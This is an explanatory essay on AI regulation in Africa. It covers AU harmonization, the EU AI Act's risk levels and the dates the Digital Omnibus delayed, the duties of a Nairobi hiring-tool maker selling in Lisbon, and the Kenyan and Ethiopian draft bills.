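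Outside money can support good work. Donors paid for much of the medicines programme, and German and EU funds help pay for the AU's data frameworks. But funders could end up choosing what the agency works on and when the work stops. This is a bigger problem for regulation than for road building, because a road remains when the grant ends, while a joint review team needs salaries every year. Fees could cover part of the cost. In the earlier example, the X-ray company would save $135,000 under the common file, so it could pay a substantial fee and still be better off. Fees work less well for rules that protect people who are not customers, because no company has a commercial reason to pay for those rules.

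### Letting states experiment first

There is also a case for not harmonizing yet. Nobody knows which AI rules work best in African conditions, and a mistake in a common rule would affect up to 55 countries at once. If Kenya requires companies to test lending software for bias and Ghana only requires them to explain refusals to customers, everyone can see which rule catches more unfair decisions. Adopting a common rule now would prevent that comparison. The Strategy leaves room for trials through regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision before the full rules apply.

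Some governments are going ahead without a regional framework. In November 2026, Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a national AI charter of ethical principles to guide its policy until 2030, according to *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026). Less than five months earlier, Zimbabwe had hosted SADC ministers reviewing the region's progress on AI governance. It would have been hard to ask Zimbabwe to wait for a regional framework that had no published completion date.

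Experiments tend to become permanent because a new regulator hires staff, companies build their products around its forms, and officials defend the system they know. Small states may also lack the people to run an experiment and will copy a neighbour or a foreign law instead. Other states learn little from an experiment unless someone records the results in a form they can compare.

A sensible compromise would be to start by harmonizing the rules where countries have least to learn from doing things differently. Two countries gain nothing from having different definitions of personal data or different forms for reporting an accident, but they may learn a good deal from trying different limits on automated lending. The Strategy proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in each country and of any incidents they cause. If states set these up in a common format before the 2027 review,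 the AU would have some evidence about which national rules to spread, and the X-ray company would have one fewer form to fill in for each country.

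## Should African rules follow the EU AI Act?

African states have good reason to borrow parts of the EU AI Act, but most probably could not administer all of it. Even the EU postponed the Act's most demanding rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. African companies that sell AI in Europe will have to follow the Act whatever their own governments decide.

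### Risk levels and dates

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work. "High-risk" uses are legal if the company behind the system meets a long list of requirements. These uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and helping decide who gets a loan, so the Nairobi company's credit-scoring software would be high-risk if it sold to a European bank. Chatbots and similar tools mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with a machine, and there are no requirements for spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

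The EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the rules for hiring and credit tools were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
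|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

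The EU delayed its rules for hiring tools by sixteen months and for medical devices by a year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Standards matter because the law presumes that a company following an official one meets the matching requirement. The European Parliament reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, by October 2026, had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

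Some European critics think the delay leaves the main problem in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### A Nairobi company with a customer in Lisbon

Suppose a company in Nairobi sells a recruitment tool to a hotel chain in Lisbon. The tool compares applicants' CVs with the job description and shows the manager the five best candidates.

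The Act covers the company because it supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is located. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU, so keeping the software on a server in Nairobi and sending only the scores to Lisbon would not exempt the company. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that a foreign company using such a tool to assess candidates based in the EU may also be directly covered, so the Nairobi company should be careful about using its own product to hire a programmer in Portugal.

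The tool is high-risk. *Employment*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, includes a nearly identical ranking tool that lists the "top 5 candidates". The manager can overrule the list, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are a main basis for the decision.

From 2 December 2027 the company will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep records, make human oversight possible and test the tool before selling it. It must also sign a declaration of conformity, put the EU's CE mark on the tool and register it. Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, lists most of these duties for medical software makers in *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*. For recruitment tools, the Act lets the company assess conformity itself, without paying an outside body.

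Unlike a competitor in Lisbon, the company must also appoint a representative established in the EU before selling the tool there, under Article 22 of the EU AI Act. The representative checks that the paperwork exists, keeps it available for ten years and answers the authorities' requests, including requests for the system's logs. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the authorities. Few people would do this job for free, and the fee is a bigger burden for a start-up with one European customer than for a company with five hundred.

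The hotel chain, as the user, has to follow the instructions and oversee the tool. If the company sells the tool before December 2027, a grace period may exempt it from the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The omnibus clarified which systems qualify, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Recruitment software changes often, so the exemption may not last long. The bans already apply, and a feature that judged applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would probably break one of them.

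The company could avoid most of this by selling a different kind of tool. The European Commission exempts tools that only schedule interviews or check a professional licence against an official register. Software that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the high-risk category because the employer does not control it.

The company's duties in Lisbon do not depend on Kenyan law. If it sells the same tool only to a hotel in Lagos, for hiring there, the EU Act does not apply, so Nigerian applicants have only the protection Nigerian law gives them.

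### What the Strategy says about foreign rules

The Continental AI Strategy gives the EU AI Act no special status. It lists the Act with Canadian and British rules among the "emerging best practices" that will be considered in African governance. The Strategy also calls for research on what has worked in countries with similar conditions, and for template laws that draw on experience from Africa and elsewhere. Relying on unsettled foreign law is risky, as the Canadian case shows. Canada's rules were only a bill, which lapsed in January 2025, six months after ministers endorsed the Strategy.

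The Strategy is still fairly close to the European approach. It calls for risk-based regulation, and Unver (2025), in *Democratic AI governance*, points out that it recommends several tools found in the Act, including regulatory sandboxes, industry codes and standards for assessing AI systems. The Strategy expresses more concern about foreign technology than about foreign law. Its first guiding principle is "Local First", and it warns that AI developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty.

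The AU also wanted to influence international rules. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that this was the Strategy's main purpose. They quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, who told ministers in Accra that the Strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact. That purpose may explain why the Strategy is vague about who should draft what. But its timetable runs to 2030, which the AU would not have needed if it had written the Strategy only for talks that ended in September 2024.

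### The Kenyan and Ethiopian bills

Kenya and Ethiopia have both drafted AI laws on the European pattern, though both were still bills in June 2026. The bills sort AI systems by risk, ban those with "unacceptable" risks and set requirements for others, according to the legal scholars Yilma and Mutung'u (2026) in an article Stuff republished from The Conversation. Kenya's bill seems to be the more recent, since Yilma and Wodajo had earlier counted only Morocco and Ethiopia as having proposed AI legislation.

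The Ethiopian draft resembles the EU Act most in Articles 5 to 8, which set out the risk-based approach and the bans. It also includes a series of criminal sanctions. These differ from the EU Act less than they may seem to, because the Act leaves many penalties to member states, which can make them criminal.

The bigger difference is in who enforces the law. The draft gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which already has a mandate to develop and market AI products, write national AI policy and help the police with AI-related crime. A software company in Addis Ababa could therefore be regulated by a competitor. The EU Act requires national authorities to act impartially, and Ethiopia would have done better to borrow that rule than the list of bans. Kenya's bill instead creates an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee.

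So two countries can follow the same foreign model and still end up with different regimes. The Nairobi company would deal with a commissioner at home and an institute in Ethiopia, and neither would have to accept the other's decisions.

### The case for borrowing

The usual argument for copying the EU AI Act is that doing so saves drafting work and makes it easier to sell in Europe. The EU took three years to go from proposal to published law, and a small ministry could reuse the text in far less time. If many African states copied it, their laws would also become more alike, which the AU has found hard to achieve by treaty.

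The gain in market access is smaller than it seems. A company that had prepared an EU-style file for Kenya could reuse it in the EU, but it would still need the representative, the declaration and the registration. Kenyan approval would not replace any of these unless the EU agreed to recognise it. An exporter can also prepare the European file even if Kenyan law doesn't require it.

This example uses invented figures to show who would pay if Kenya copied the EU AI Act. Suppose 40 Kenyan companies make high-risk AI tools and four of them sell in Europe. An EU-style compliance file costs $60,000, and a simpler Kenyan one would cost $20,000. If Kenya copied the EU, the four exporters would each need one file instead of two, saving $80,000 in total. The other 36 would each pay $40,000 more than under the simpler law, or $1.44 million in total. The stricter law might still be worth it for the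 protection it gave Kenyan job applicants, but only if Kenyan officials had time to review the files.

The argument is stronger for imported AI. A large American supplier that sells a hiring tool in Europe will have to write the technical documentation the Act requires, and Malawi could ask for the same documents at almost no cost to either side. The documents might describe tests on European applicants, so Malawi would need some local testing. But its regulator would start with far more information than it could gather alone.

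Copying the EU Act saves drafting work, but a country that copied the 2024 text is already behind, because the omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, added a ban and softened the duty to train staff in AI. Adopting every amendment would in effect let the EU write the country's law. Otherwise, the two texts will diverge and companies will lose the benefit of a shared one.

### The case against a European transplant

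Yilma and Mutung'u argue in Stuff that the EU's approach to AI law assumes well-funded regulators, mature digital markets and consumers who know their rights, and that many African countries have none of these. Their main evidence is data protection, because African states took their first data protection and cybercrime laws directly from European models, and many countries with data protection laws still have no oversight body or have one that lacks the money to enforce them. They agree that Africa needs AI laws, and they do not think the EU's approach is wrong in itself.

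They would start by asking what AI is doing in Africa, who benefits when governments use it for policing or welfare, and who is harmed when it goes wrong. They would also ask who controls the data. American, Chinese and European companies collect large amounts of it from African users, with little accountability to African regulators. The EU's risk levels don't help much with that question, because they classify systems by what they do, regardless of who owns the data behind them.

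The best reply is that weak enforcement would hurt a home-grown law just as much. If Kenya can't pay inspectors, it can't enforce either a European-style rule or a Kenyan one. Yilma and Mutung'u suggest only tentatively that foreign origins explain the poor enforcement of data protection, and lack of money explains it at least as well. Their objection is stronger against complicated laws than against European ones. But the EU Act is very complicated, and a ministry that copies it takes on all of its paperwork.

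Some critics of the European model want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as health care until better rules exist. A health ministry could enforce this fairly easily in public hospitals by not buying the software. But Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and where there are few specialists, stopping the software may mean nobody reads the scan. A rule that a nurse or doctor must confirm each result would be less drastic. The moratorium would also need a definition of "high-risk", the part of the European model these critics would find hardest to do without.

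### Borrowing in parts

Unver thinks African governments can use many of the Act's tools, such as the requirements for high-risk systems, technical standards, market inspections and sandboxes. But he rejects the Act as a blueprint because it gives citizens little say. Its rights to an explanation and to complain help only after a system has affected someone. He wants the AU to promote permanent forums where citizens can debate and influence decisions, such as how to assess and monitor AI.

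Forums would address a gap, since an applicant in Lilongwe may care about different faults in a hiring tool than an engineer in Brussels does. But forums cost money, and the people with time to attend may not be the ones rejected by the software. Governments that use AI to watch their critics are also unlikely to seek their advice. A cheaper start would be to consult trade unions, patients' groups and speakers of smaller languages before approving particular systems.

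Another option is to build on data protection law. Brookings (2024) recommended this in a March commentary that counted about 36 African countries with data protection rules. It urged governments to extend those rules to cover data quality and the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. This would avoid creating a new regulator but give more work to the underfunded authorities that Yilma and Mutung'u describe.

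A recent European provision would ease the conflict between privacy rules and tests for bias. The omnibus widened an exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find and correct bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. An African state could add a similar exception to its existing data protection law without adopting the rest of the Act. Its data protection authority would have to stop companies from using the exception as an excuse to collect any data they wanted.

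### European money and African rules

Germany and the EU also help pay for African rule-making. Their Data Governance in Africa Initiative, which AUDA-NEPAD and German Development Cooperation run together, supported the December 2025 workshop on the AU's three draft data frameworks, according to MEA Tech Watch. At the opening, Tobias Thiel of GIZ backed a trusted, interoperable and "rights-respecting" African data system.

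The funding shows that Europeans had access while African officials were settling the texts, but not that they wrote or changed any clauses. Thiel's language would suit an EU official, but the AU had committed itself to protecting personal data in the Malabo Convention two years before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation. European influence on African data law is also older than this programme, as the early borrowed statutes show. The programme deals with data, so it is weak evidence of European influence on the AI Strategy, for which UNESCO provided the technical support.

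Comparing the drafts from before and after the funders commented would provide better evidence. Even then, a clause that suited Europe might suit Africans too. Easier data transfers would help a European cloud company, but they would also help the Nairobi company sell in Lagos. The AU could settle much of the doubt by publishing the drafts and the funders' comments, which would cost it very little.
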